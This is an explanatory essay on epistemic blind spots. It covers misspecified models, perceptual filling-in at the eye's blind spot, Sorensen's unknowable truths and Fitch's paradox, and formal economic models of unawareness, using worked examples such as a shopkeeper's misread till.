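# Epistemic blind spots: how a model of the world can hide parts of reality from the agent that holds it

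## What an epistemic blind spot is

An epistemic blind spot is something an agent needs to know but doesn't notice is missing from its model of the world or of itself. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and an agent is anything that acts on information, such as a person, an animal, a company, or a computer program. The name comes from the blind spot of the eye, a patch of the retina that detects no light and that hardly anyone notices. Philosophers have approached the subject by studying ignorance, economists and statisticians by studying models that exclude the truth, and psychologists by studying people's confidence in things they have not seen.

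### Models, priors and hypotheses

A *world-model* is whatever an agent uses to represent how things are and to predict what will happen. A shopkeeper's world-model includes where the stock sits and how much cash the till should hold at closing time. A *self-model* is the part of an agent's model that represents the agent's own abilities, motives and workings. The shopkeeper's belief that she counts cash accurately belongs to her self-model. An agent may not recognise either kind of model as a model. Metzinger's *Precis of Being No One* describes even the simplest conscious experience as a global model of reality that the system holding it cannot recognise as a model. On this view, the shopkeeper seems to see her shop directly, even though her experience is a representation of it.

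Much of a world-model consists of degrees of confidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* calls credences. Someone who is 80% confident of a possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it, and credences in a full set of rival possibilities should add up to 1. A *prior* is the set of credences an agent has before new evidence comes in. Suppose a shopkeeper's till keeps coming up short, and she can think of two explanations: her clerk miscounts (credence 0.9) or her clerk steals (0.1).

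*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for revising a prior. The agent multiplies its credence in each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. According to the handbook chapter *Conditionalization*, the idea behind the rule is that if an agent thought something likely on the supposition that an event happened, it should think it likely once it learns that the event did happen. If the clerk miscounts, the till should be short on about half of all evenings and over on the rest. A thief might leave it short on nine evenings in ten. After five straight short evenings, the product for theft is 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.059, and the product for miscounting is 0.9 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.028. The shopkeeper's credence in theft should therefore rise from 0.1 to about 0.68, and after ten straight short evenings it should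 be near 0.98.

The *hypothesis space* is the set of possibilities to which an agent gives a probability above zero, and the shopkeeper's has two members. Suppose that the clerk is honest and careful, and that the till's software books some card payments as cash. The shopkeeper then has a *misspecified model*, one whose hypothesis space does not contain the truth. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, describe the general case, in which the learner uses one class of models while the process that produces the data belongs to a broader class and may lie outside the learner's. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) defines misspecification in terms of the prior, which is misspecified when the truth lies outside its support, roughly the possibilities to which it gives weight. More evidence does not help the shopkeeper, because the software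 fault started with a probability of zero and updating can only multiply that probability, which leaves it at zero.

The agent also gets no warning of its blind spot. In the formal set-up of *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), the agent never observes a result that all its hypotheses rule out, so it is "never surprised", even when the true process is not among them. The shopkeeper is in the same position. Either theft or miscounting by the clerk could leave the till short, so each evening's count looks like ordinary evidence, and she moves towards a false accusation without making an error in her reasoning.

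### The two conditions

This is an epistemic blind spot for two reasons. First, the shopkeeper needs to know about the software, because otherwise she will sack an honest clerk and the till will stay short. Second, nothing in her model indicates that anything is missing. If she had assigned a 5% probability to "some cause I haven't thought of", she still wouldn't have known about the software, but her model would have allowed for an unknown cause, and she might have looked for it.

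Ignorance in the everyday sense differs from a blind spot because the agent has a question, such as who left the back door unlocked, and knows that she doesn't know the answer. In error, she has a false answer, as when she expects a delivery on Tuesday and it comes on Wednesday. A harmless simplification leaves out something the agent has no use for, such as bridge heights in a road atlas for car drivers.

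Blind spots and errors tend to occur together. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, calls error a matter of commission and ignorance a matter of omission, but adds that ignorance often leads to error, because people seldom leave a gap blank and instead fill it in the easiest or most attractive way. The shopkeeper's belief about her clerk is an error, and the blind spot explains why careful thought does not correct it. A guess that fills a gap can also happen to be right, but the blind spot remains because nothing marks the guess as a guess.

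Philosophers mostly use "ignorance" more broadly than "blind spot". Peels and Blaauw, in *The Epistemic Dimensions of Ignorance*, report two main views, on which ignorance is the absence of knowledge or the absence of true belief. Most blind spots count as ignorance on either view. A lucky guess counts only on the first, because it is a true belief but not knowledge. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ignorance*, Rik Peels also distinguishes six varieties of ignorance. In three, a person disbelieves a truth, suspends judgement on it, or has not yet made up their mind. In the other three, the person has never considered the truth. They may be ready to accept it as soon as they do, need more evidence, or lack the concepts or abilities to consider it at all. Blind spots mostly involve truths an agent has never considered. They range from unawareness, where the agent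 has no conception of a possibility, to missing things anyone could grasp immediately, such as the gorilla that people busy with a counting task fail to see in plain view.

Pritchard (2021), in *Ignorance and Inquiry*, defends a third view, that ignorance implies an intellectual failing. He argues that someone in the distant past who thought the earth was flat was not ignorant, because nothing available to her could have led her to the truth. An agent can have an epistemic blind spot, by contrast, without any such failing, and can be harmed by it even when unable to remove it.

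### The blind spot of the eye

In vertebrates, the nerve fibres that carry signals away from the retina run across its front, the side facing the light. They gather at the optic disc and pass through the retina there, leaving no room for light-detecting cells, so an image that falls on the disc produces no signal. Octopuses and squid have no such gap because their fibres leave from behind the receptors. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* (Weil and Rees, 2011) puts the blind patch at roughly 5 degrees across, the width of about ten full moons in a row, with its centre 15 degrees from the point of sharpest vision.

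*Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* describes the usual way to find the eye's blind spot. The viewer draws a cross on the left of a sheet of paper and a black disc about ten centimetres to its right, then closes the left eye, looks at the cross with the right eye from about 40 centimetres away, and moves their head slightly until the disc vanishes. The viewer then sees blank paper where the disc was, or more lines if the page is lined, rather than a hole.

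Weil and Rees describe two accounts of how this happens. In the first, the brain ignores the absence of information and labels the region "more of the same". In the second, it builds content for the region, point by point, in the parts of the visual cortex that are laid out like a map of the visual field. They think the evidence favours the second account for the blind spot. After people watch filled-in movement at the blind spot of one eye, they see an illusory after-effect of movement through the other eye, which suggests that motion-sensitive cells adapted to movement in a region where the first eye detects no light. In anaesthetised monkeys, cells in the primary visual cortex that represent the blind spot respond during filling-in, and they respond more strongly to a bar that spans the blind spot than to one that touches only one side of it. Brain scans of people show a weakly responding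 region for the blind spot in the primary visual cortex, but no such gap in the next area, V2.

*Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people rely on filled-in visual content when they have something better to go on. It reports five experiments with a total of 100 participants. Shutter glasses showed each image to one eye only. Participants saw two striped discs, one on either side, and had to pick the one with unbroken stripes. Some discs had a small central patch where the stripes ran crosswise. When the patch was visible, participants chose correctly almost every time. In the key trials, the centre of one disc fell on a blind spot, the other disc was in full view, and both looked unbroken. Only the disc on the blind spot could be hiding a patch, so the sensible choice was the other one. Participants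 were instead about 13.8% more likely to choose the disc on the blind spot.

The controls make other explanations of this result unlikely. People also slightly favoured discs in nearby parts of the same half of the visual field, but the effect at the blind spot was more than nine percentage points larger. When Ehinger and colleagues instead asked for the disc *with* the patch, participants tended to avoid the one in the blind spot, which was again the wrong choice. A final experiment ruled out the possibility that they had merely learned that broken stripes never appeared there.

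A preference in either direction is possible only if the brain holds some trace of which disc lies on the blind spot, and Ehinger's group had earlier found signs of such a trace in recordings of brain activity. They infer that the information exists but that the decision does not use it. In the definition, then, "registering" an omission has to mean registering it where it can affect what the agent does. They tentatively suggest that people prefer the invented stripes because a region that sends no signals cannot contradict the brain's prediction, so the filled-in image may seem cleaner than a real one.

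People do not trust every image that their brain completes. Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026), in *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, showed participants whole lines, lines with a gap, lines that ran behind a disc, and illusory lines that were suggested but not drawn. In the third experiment, participants judged whether the middle of each line ran straight on, then said which of two judgements they trusted more. They chose the judgement about the whole line more than nine times in ten. They tended to see the hidden and illusory lines as continuous, which indicates that their brains were completing them, but they trusted their judgements about these lines no more than those about lines with a visible gap.

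People remain confident in what they see even where the eye itself has a gap. The centre of the retina has no rods, the cells that serve vision in dim light. Men and Schütz (2026), in *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*, tested 18 people with patterns that only rods could detect. Accuracy was 54% for patterns at the centre of vision, barely better than guessing, and 92% for patterns off to the side. When the side pattern was continuous, participants were still more confident in their judgement of the central pattern in roughly two choices out of three. When the side pattern was broken, they showed no clear preference. Some of this confidence may be a habit from daylight, when central vision is reliable. Baykan and colleagues conclude that confidence depends on awareness of the gap rather than on the type of completion. That conclusion is not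 secure, because it rests on comparing separate experiments with different displays, but it supports including the agent's failure to notice what is missing in the definition of an epistemic blind spot.

### Three hard cases

A doctor waiting for a biopsy result knows exactly what information she needs and lacks, so her ignorance is not a blind spot. Haas and Vogt, in *Ignorance and investigation*, call this "registered ignorance" and count it as an achievement, a step towards finding out. It is harder to say how much an agent has to register. Rescher points out that nobody can identify a particular fact as one they do not know, since to call it a fact is already to claim to know it. People can know that a question is open or, more vaguely, that there are facts they are missing. The vague admission is too easy to make to count as registered ignorance. The shopkeeper would readily agree that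 she doesn't know everything, and she would still not check the software. Haas and Vogt describe a better case, in which a woman has never heard of evolutionary biology but senses that she does not understand how kinds of living things come to differ. She cannot say what would fill the gap, but she knows roughly where it is, and that is enough for her to start asking.

By that standard, even a visible obstacle may leave a blind spot. Baykan and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people estimated how many objects a partly covered scene contained. Although they could see the cover, they underestimated the number of hidden objects and were as confident as when nothing was covered.

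A forgotten gap is a less clear case. Suppose a driver learns that her mirrors do not show the lane beside her, but a month later she changes lanes without looking over her shoulder. Haas and Vogt would not call her ignorant if she still knows about the gap but doesn't recall it, because failing to recall something is different from not knowing it. But her model of the road at that moment had an empty lane and no gap in it. On the definition used here, she had a blind spot then and loses it as soon as something reminds her, so a blind spot belongs to an agent at a particular time.

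Gaps may be especially easy to forget. Someone who wears cracked glasses soon stops noticing the cracks, and may forget they exist until one gets in the way of something they need to see. One suggested but speculative reason is that the brain responds mainly to failed predictions, and a constant gap produces none. Participants in Ehinger and colleagues' experiments each located their own blind spots six times, by moving a flickering spot around a screen and adjusting it to fill the gap, yet they went on trusting what they saw there. This resembles forgetting, but the experiments did not test whether the participants had forgotten anything.

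Last, some gaps do no harm. Pritchard's examples are the number of grains of sand on a beach and the number of teaspoons in the canteen drawers, truths that no sensible inquirer would pursue. Haas and Vogt similarly distinguish the mere absence of knowledge from a lack, which is the absence of knowledge that ought to be there. Only a lack can be a blind spot. The agent's own opinion does not settle whether a gap is a lack. As Pritchard says, not caring about a truth does not exempt a person from being ignorant of it. A harmless gap can also become a lack when the agent's needs change and the model does not. The road atlas that served the car driver well can send a lorry under a bridge that is too low for it.

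The eye's own blind spot is a case of this kind. With both eyes open, each eye covers the other's gap, so the blind spot does almost no harm. It meets the definition only when one eye is closed and the image of something that matters falls on the optic disc. Disease can remove this protection. Weil and Rees report that people whose retinas have been damaged by macular degeneration or infection also experience filling-in, across gaps as wide as 6 degrees. The filled-in picture then hides a loss they need to know about.

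## Truths that a particular agent cannot know

Some truths are logically impossible for a particular agent to know, however good its evidence and reasoning. The philosopher Roy Sorensen drew attention to these truths in the early 1980s and called them blindspots. Dodd (2015), in *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots*, adopts Sorensen's definition. A proposition is a blindspot for someone at a given time if it is consistent (it could be true) but that person cannot know it at that time. "Sorensen blindspot" is a safer name than "blindspot" alone, because the agent may not need to know such a truth and may be well aware that something is missing.

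### Bob and the rain

The standard example is "It is raining and Bob does not know that it is raining." This could easily be true, for instance if Bob is asleep in a room without windows. To see why Bob cannot know it, suppose that he does:

1. Bob knows the following: it is raining and Bob does not know that it is raining.
2. Therefore Bob knows that it is raining, and Bob knows that he does not know that it is raining.
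3. Therefore Bob knows that it is raining, and Bob does not know that it is raining.

The step to line 2 relies on the principle that someone who knows two things together knows each of them (knowledge distributes over "and"). The step to line 3 relies on the principle that knowledge implies truth, so if Bob knows that he does not know something, he does not know it. Line 3 is a contradiction, so line 1 must be false.

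Alice can know the sentence about Bob without contradiction, because the last line then becomes "Alice knows that it is raining, and Bob does not know that it is raining". She can find this out by looking out of the window and then looking in on Bob. Bob can know the next morning that it rained in the night and that he did not know it at the time.

Sorensen (1982), in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, used such cases against two natural assumptions: that whatever one person can know, anyone else can know, and that whatever a person can know at one time, they can know at any other. Suppose John is adopted and will first learn this on his eighteenth birthday. At nineteen he can know that he first learned it that day, but at sixteen he cannot know that he will. If he will never find out, his mother can know that, but John cannot.

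### Moore's sentence and Fitch's result

Sorensen got the idea from a puzzle about belief. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed the sentence "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the common explanation of its oddness is that the speaker contradicts himself without uttering a contradiction. Anyone else can say the same thing about Moore, and it may well be true.

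If Moore means that he lacks the belief, rather than that he believes he stayed at home, his sentence has the same form as the one about Bob, with belief in place of knowledge. But beliefs can be false, so the step to line 3 no longer works. In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) shows that two assumptions are needed instead: the believer's beliefs are consistent, and when she believes something, she also believes that she believes it. Such a person can't believe Moore's sentence, because she would then believe both that she believes she went to the pictures and that she doesn't believe it. Someone less aware of her own beliefs could believe the sentence, but she would be wrong, so she still wouldn't know it.

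Yamada, who treats knowledge as true belief, also proves that every sentence an agent logically cannot know is equivalent to a Moore sentence. If an agent logically cannot know a sentence, then the sentence's truth implies that the agent does not know it, so the sentence is equivalent to "this is true and I do not know it". That form can be hard to spot. In one of Sorensen's examples, a preacher tells an agnostic, "You agnostics anger God." This can be true only if God exists and the listener does not believe it, so the listener cannot know it while remaining an agnostic.

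Only Bob is unable to know Bob's sentence, but in 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that extends the point to everybody. Suppose the number of grains of sand on a certain beach was even at noon yesterday, and nobody ever knows that it was. Then "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. If someone knew this at some time, the same three lines would lead to a contradiction, so nobody can ever know it. So if there is a truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody can know. It follows that if every truth is knowable, every truth is known to someone at some time.

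The logician Alonzo Church devised Fitch's proof in an anonymous referee's report of 1945, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002). The proof threatens theories on which truth is whatever people could in principle find out, because their defenders usually want to admit that some truths stay unknown. Timothy Williamson calls this an embarrassment for those theories rather than a paradox, because common sense never held that all truths are knowable. Dorothy Edgington tries to save a version of the idea by letting the knower belong to a different possible situation, in which someone could know that the actual one contains a truth nobody noticed. That person would be an outsider who could know Fitch's truth, as Alice was for Bob. But it is hard to see how someone in a situation that never came about could have thoughts about the actual one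 in particular. Philosophers still disagree about whether the proof goes wrong, and where.

### The surprise examination

Sorensen applied the notion to an old puzzle. A teacher whose class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday announces a test for next week and adds that the students will not know beforehand which day it is on. A student objects that this is impossible. If there had been no test by Thursday, the class would know it was coming on Friday, so a Friday test would be no surprise. With Friday ruled out, the class could predict a Wednesday test on Tuesday and, with Wednesday ruled out too, a Monday test on Sunday. Yet a teacher who makes this announcement can plainly still surprise the class.

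Sorensen argues that the student is wrong to rule out Friday. Suppose it is Thursday and there has been no test. If the announcement is true, the test is on Friday and the students do not know that it is. This has the same form as the sentence about Bob, so the students cannot know it. They therefore no longer know that the announcement is true, and they cannot use it to predict Friday's test. The teacher's colleagues, who have the same information, can use it because the surprise is not meant for them.

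The announcement resembles another of Sorensen's examples, "If Ralph survived, he is the only one who knows it." Other people can know that this sentence is true, or that Ralph survived, but not both at once. In the same way, the students can know on Sunday that the announcement is true, but they lose that knowledge if they learn on Thursday that there has been no test.

This solution has the strange consequence that the students lose knowledge without forgetting anything and without any sign that the teacher is unreliable. Another natural objection is that real students would simply expect a test on Friday. Sorensen replies that real students also know that most teachers would rather give an unsurprising test than none. W. V. Quine avoided the loss of knowledge by holding that the students never know the announcement is true. That is hard to accept, since they seem to learn from it that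 a test is coming. Sorensen's account allows that they do learn this, and it also explains why the colleagues can predict what the students cannot.

### Hopes and decisions

Dodd argues that hopes produce Sorensen blindspots too. His example is "Bob knows that it is raining and Bob hopes that it is raining." This can be true, because people sometimes know things without knowing that they know them. Bob might correctly work out that it is raining, wrongly think that he merely believes it, and go on hoping. But to know the whole sentence, he would have to know that he knows it is raining. Dodd assumes that people hope only for things they are not certain of, and that someone who knows that she knows something has at least some chance of being certain of it. He concludes that Bob cannot know the sentence.

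This argument is less secure than the one about rain. Someone can have some chance of being certain and still be uncertain, so Dodd seems to need the stronger claim that knowing that one knows always brings certainty. He is sympathetic to that claim but does not defend it.

If Dodd is right, finding something out can deprive people of some understanding of themselves. He follows the philosopher Luc Bovens, who thinks that people learn what they really want by dwelling on their hopes. Someone who hopes to win a prize, for example, may realize that the recognition would not mean much to them. Dodd imagines Gene, who learns about himself only from his current states of mind, and Tina, who learns about herself only from her past ones. Suppose each hopes for something, then learns that it has happened and knows that they know this. Neither can then know that they currently hope for it. Gene therefore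 loses his chance to learn from the hope, while Tina gains one because she can now look back on it as a past hope.

People also cannot know what they will decide immediately before they decide it, because if they knew, they would have nothing left to decide. Some philosophers have inferred from this that decisions have no causes, since anyone could in principle predict a caused decision, including the person making it. Sorensen answers that a decision may have causes that the person making it cannot know.

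### Knowing one's own limits

Liu (2019), in *Two Tales of Epistemic Models*, presents a puzzle from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, about agents who try to know the limits of their own knowledge. Suppose Ann is a good but imperfect knower. Whenever she knows something, she knows that she knows it, but when she doesn't know something, she sometimes fails to realise that she doesn't. An ideal knower would always realise this. Ann apparently cannot know what kind of knower she is.

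Bill, who knows what kind of knower Ann is, asks her whether she knows a certain fact. Both of them say only what they know and are as helpful as they can be. Ann doesn't know the fact, and she doesn't know that she doesn't, so she can't answer yes or no. Bill can infer from her silence that she doesn't know the fact, because if she did, she would know that she did and say so. But if Ann knew what kind of knower she was, she could draw the same conclusion from her own silence. She would then know that she didn't know the fact, as an ideal knower would.

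Liu also gives a smaller model with two possible situations. In one it is raining and Ann cannot tell whether it is, and in the other it is dry and she knows it. Suppose it is raining. If Ann knew what she would know in each situation, she could reason that she is unsure only when it is raining, and so work out the weather without looking outside.

Liu seems right to see this as a limit on such models, which a theorist describes from the outside and the agent inside cannot fully use. People can know that they overlook some of their own ignorance, but if Ann is to stay as she is, she cannot know exactly which situations she can and cannot tell apart.

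### How much these limits matter

These truths can seem like mere logical curiosities, because Bob can still look outside and learn that it is raining, which is all he needs to choose a coat. Kang (1990), in *Frederic Fitch and epistemic blindspotting*, points out that Fitch's result does not stop anyone from knowing simple truths like this. Neil Tennant likewise distinguishes "structural" unknowability, which comes from logic alone, from a more substantial kind that would come from the subject matter itself.

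Learning does not fill this kind of gap, because it makes the missing truth false. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) gives Moore's sentence as the typical example of a truth that becomes false when announced. Sorensen imagines a radio announcer who tells the audience, "Today's anonymous sponsor is Alvin White." The listeners can learn who the sponsor is, because the announcer is more likely to have let the name slip than to have lied. But once they know, the sponsor is no longer anonymous to them, so they never know the whole statement to be true.

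The objection is largely right about facts in the outside world, but it has less force against the self-model. Whenever an agent fails to know some truth, there is also a truth about that failure, "this is so and I do not know it", which the agent cannot know at the time. No agent can therefore have a complete self-model unless it knows everything. The shopkeeper's accountant could know that the till software is at fault and that the shopkeeper does not know it. The shopkeeper could not know both, because learning of the fault would make the second untrue. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026), a paper on risk management, applies this difference to institutions. It argues that statements of the form "this is so, but the institution does not know it" are useful in an audit but become unstable if the same institution has to know them as part of its ordinary output.

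An agent can still know that it has blindspots, and this knowledge may be quite specific. If Bob is awake in his windowless room, he can know that either it is raining and he doesn't know it, or it is dry and he doesn't know that. Each half is a Sorensen blindspot for him, but he can know the whole statement. An author who admits in a preface that the book must contain a mistake somewhere is in a similar position, except that the mistake could be in any statement in the book. Kang proves that nobody can identify a particular truth as one that nobody can know, and concludes that "we cannot locate them". The author doesn't know which page to check, but Bob has at least narrowed his blindspot down to two possibilities and knows that looking out of a window would settle the matter.

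Bob, awake, has a Sorensen blindspot but no epistemic blindspot, because he knows what he is missing. The shopkeeper has both. Both people's gaps are specific to them at a particular time, and someone else may easily see what they miss. But the shopkeeper's gap came from the two explanations she started with, and she could have avoided it by starting differently, whereas even a perfect reasoner who had not seen the weather would have Bob's. The remedies also differ, because the fact that the software is at fault remains true once the shopkeeper learns it. Bob also understands the sentence he cannot know and can suspect that it is true, while the shopkeeper cannot suspect a software fault that has never occurred to her.

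## Possibilities an agent cannot conceive

Economists call the shopkeeper's condition *unawareness*. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than of information. An unaware person has never considered that a particular thing could happen, whereas someone who only lacks information knows what could have happened but not what did.

Schipper adds unawareness to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a person can list every relevant possibility and give each a probability, as a roulette player can. Under ambiguity, she can still make the list but struggles to assign the probabilities, as she might when predicting whether two governments will sign a treaty this year. Under unawareness, her list is missing some of the relevant possibilities.

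Being unaware of a possibility also differs from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who gives a software fault a probability of zero must give "no fault" a probability of 1, and should bet on that at any odds. The shopkeeper has no view either way. Many formal theories therefore include a principle of *symmetry*, which holds that an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its opposite.

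Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS because she had not foreseen that there could be such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have realised at once that she didn't know. Economists care about cases like this because people cannot write contracts about things they have not foreseen. The economist Oliver Hart, for instance, planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might not allow the driveway where he wanted it.

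### Knowledge as a set of states

The usual economic model of knowledge starts with a set of *states*, Ω, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An *event* is a set of states, so "it is raining" is the set of states in which it is raining, and ¬E ("not E") is the set of states outside E. In each state, the agent considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it holds in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which she knows E. Since K(E) is also an event, the model can represent knowledge about knowledge, such as K(¬K(E)), "she knows that she does not know E".

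Dekel and colleagues try to fit unawareness into this model with a story about Sherlock Holmes's Watson. In state *a*, a man breaks into a house and the dog barks. In state *b*, a strange dog gets in and the cat howls. In state *c*, nobody gets in and both animals stay quiet. Watson draws the right conclusion from a noise, but it doesn't occur to him that silence is informative too. So he considers only *a* possible in state *a*, only *b* in state *b*, and all three in state *c*.

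Watson knows that a man broke in when the state is *a*, but not when it is *b* or *c*. In *b* he can rule out *a*, so he knows that he does not know. In *c* he cannot rule out *a*, the state in which he would know, so he does not know that he does not know. This double ignorance looks like unawareness, because people who are merely uncertain usually know that they are uncertain.

The problem arises when we ask whether Watson is aware of his own unawareness. U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, so Watson's unawareness of the man is the event {*c*}. Watson does not know in any of the three states that the true state is *c*. "Watson does not know that it is *c*" therefore holds in all three, and Watson knows it. He has some knowledge about {*c*}, so by the same test he is aware of it. But {*c*} is the event that he is unaware of the man, so the model makes him aware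 of his own unawareness.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Dekel and colleagues prove that the problem does not depend on this example. They use four conditions, in which ⊆ means "is contained in", ∩ means "and", and ∅ is the event that holds in no state:

- *Plausibility*: an agent who is unaware of an event does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
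- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that she is unaware of a particular event. In symbols, K(U(E)) = ∅.
- *AU reflection*, which Dekel and colleagues call AU introspection: an agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware that she is unaware of it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
- *Necessitation*: an agent knows whatever holds in every state. In symbols, K(Ω) = Ω.

Suppose that in some state the shopkeeper is unaware of the software fault.

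1. By AU reflection, she is unaware that she is unaware of it.
2. By plausibility, she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of it.
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows that she is unaware of it, so "she does not know that she is unaware of it" holds in every state.
4. By necessitation, she knows whatever holds in every state, so she does know that she does not know that she is unaware of it.

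Line 4 contradicts line 2, so there can be no such state. In symbols, the proof is a single chain:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The agent is therefore aware of everything. Dropping necessitation does not help if the agent still knows whatever follows from what she knows, a condition called *monotonicity*. Every event implies Ω, so an agent who knew anything would know Ω. But the chain shows that an unaware agent does not know Ω, so an agent who was unaware of one thing would know nothing.

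Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. By necessitation, the shopkeeper knows whatever is true in every state in Ω, including the states with a software fault. But if she has never thought of such a fault, her own descriptions should leave it out.

### Richer and poorer descriptions

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already found one way to separate the analyst's view from the agent's. They kept a single set of states and added a list of the sentences the agent is aware of in each state. The agent explicitly knows a sentence only if it holds in every state she considers possible and is on her list. If it holds in all those states but isn't on her list, she knows it only implicitly. Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret, and compares it to Isaac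 Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity but not to be aware of it.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, instead use several sets of states, or spaces, ordered by how much they can express. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a lattice. Schipper illustrates it with a firm worth 100 dollars a share. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would take 20 dollars off the value, but not of a possible innovation that would add 20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen, and each knows that the other has not thought of it. If the two effects simply add up, the example needs these four spaces:

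| What the states describe | Possible values of a share | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | 80, 100 or 120 dollars | The analyst's |
| Lawsuit only | 80 or 100 dollars | The owner's |
| Innovation only | 100 or 120 dollars | The buyer's |
| Neither | 100 dollars | The view that each attributes to the other |

Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer space. The counterpart leaves out whatever the poorer space cannot express. Suppose the lawsuit will happen and the innovation will not. The owner considers two states possible, "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", both in the lawsuit-only space. In that space, he takes the buyer to have thought of neither event, so he thinks she considers only one state possible, the single state of the poorest space.

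Now the buyer offers 100 dollars a share. She wants to buy because she thinks the shares are worth 100 or 120 dollars, and the owner wants to sell because he thinks they are worth 80 or 100. In standard models, people who differ only in their information cannot both expect to gain from a trade while it is common knowledge that both are willing. If neither the buyer nor the owner ever rules out the true state, her willingness implies that the shares are worth at least 100 dollars in every relevant state, and his implies that they are worth at most 100. The shares must then be worth exactly 100 dollars, so neither would gain from the trade.

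The owner has no reason to be suspicious, however, because he thinks the buyer has thought of nothing that could change the value and is therefore indifferent to trading at 100. The buyer explains his acceptance in the same way. Heifetz and colleagues, who use changes of 10 rather than 20, conclude that both can strictly prefer to trade even when their willingness is common knowledge. Each correctly thinks the other has missed something. If only the lawsuit happens, the buyer has overpaid by 20 dollars a share, and if only the innovation happens, the owner has sold for 20 dollars a share too little.

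The lattice avoids the contradiction because "not E" no longer covers every state outside E. The innovation happens in some states and does not happen in others, but the states of the poorer spaces do not specify whether it happens. "The owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" holds only in states that can express the innovation. The states the owner considers possible cannot express it, so he does not know that the statement holds, and necessitation does not imply that he does. The chain of symbols now ends at U(E), where it began, rather than at ∅.

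This solution gives up the rule of ordinary logic that "E, and either E or F" means the same as E. In the lattice, "there will be an innovation, and there will be either an innovation or a lawsuit" differs from "there will be an innovation", because only someone who has thought of the lawsuit can consider the longer statement. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, adds that the lattice model does not strictly satisfy KU introspection as Dekel and colleagues stated it, because the model replaces the one impossible event ∅ with a separate impossible event for each space.

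### Is one set of states enough?

In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) accept the proof but still think a single set of states can represent unawareness. A model includes some states because they represent situations the analyst wants to describe, and others only because the agent cannot rule them out. For example, to model rational players who doubt each other's rationality, an analyst has to include states in which the players are irrational, though she does not expect them to be. Fritz and Lederman see no reason to impose the conditions on unawareness in states of this second kind.

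Fritz and Lederman argue that KU introspection has to fail in some states. If the shopkeeper is unaware of the fault, AU reflection and plausibility imply that she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of the fault. In these models, an agent fails to know something only if she considers possible a state in which it is false. The model must therefore contain a state in which the shopkeeper knows that she is unaware of the fault. This state violates KU introspection, but it represents only the limits of her knowledge. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which the agent is unaware of something in the state the analyst cares about, and the conditions hold there.

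They also point out a new difficulty. It seems natural that anyone who is aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B. Together with symmetry, this principle makes an agent who is aware of anything aware of everything, even if both principles hold in just one state. Any event E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", so an agent who is aware of E is aware of Ω and, by symmetry, of ∅. But ∅ is the same set as "∅ and F" for any event F, so she is also aware of F.

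Fritz and Lederman reply that the answer depends on what "aware" means. It can mean attending to something, having the concepts to think about it, or being able to work through a sentence about it. Inspector Gregory understood Holmes's remark that the dog had done nothing in the night, but he had not been attending to that fact until Holmes mentioned it. Someone without the concept of a black hole could not think about black holes even if he tried. The principle about "A and B" is plausible for sentences, which have parts, but less so for events, which in these models are only sets of states. A person without the concept of a black hole can conceive of there being both a sheep and no sheep. That is the same event as there being both a black hole and no black hole, because both are impossible.

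The shopkeeper is like Gregory. She knows what a software fault is, so one remark from her accountant would make her aware of that possibility, whereas nobody could have reminded the doctor of AIDS.

Holliday rejects the part of plausibility on which an unaware agent does not know that she does not know. The agent can never know that she is unaware of the fault, so "she does not know that she is unaware of the fault" is true in every state. Because an event is a set of states, this is the same event as "it is raining or it is not raining", which she knows. She can know this event without thinking of it as a fact about a software fault. Holliday compares her to a student who knows a number without knowing all the sums that produce it.

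"A nuclear weapon will end the war, but we do not believe that one will" is a Sorensen blindspot. Nobody can rationally believe it of themselves, and plausibility, if restated in terms of belief, implies that everyone must be aware of this claim. Yet many people at the start of the Second World War had never thought of nuclear weapons. Holliday makes an exception to plausibility for cases where the agent's lack of knowledge holds in every state, and shows that the conditions then allow unawareness.

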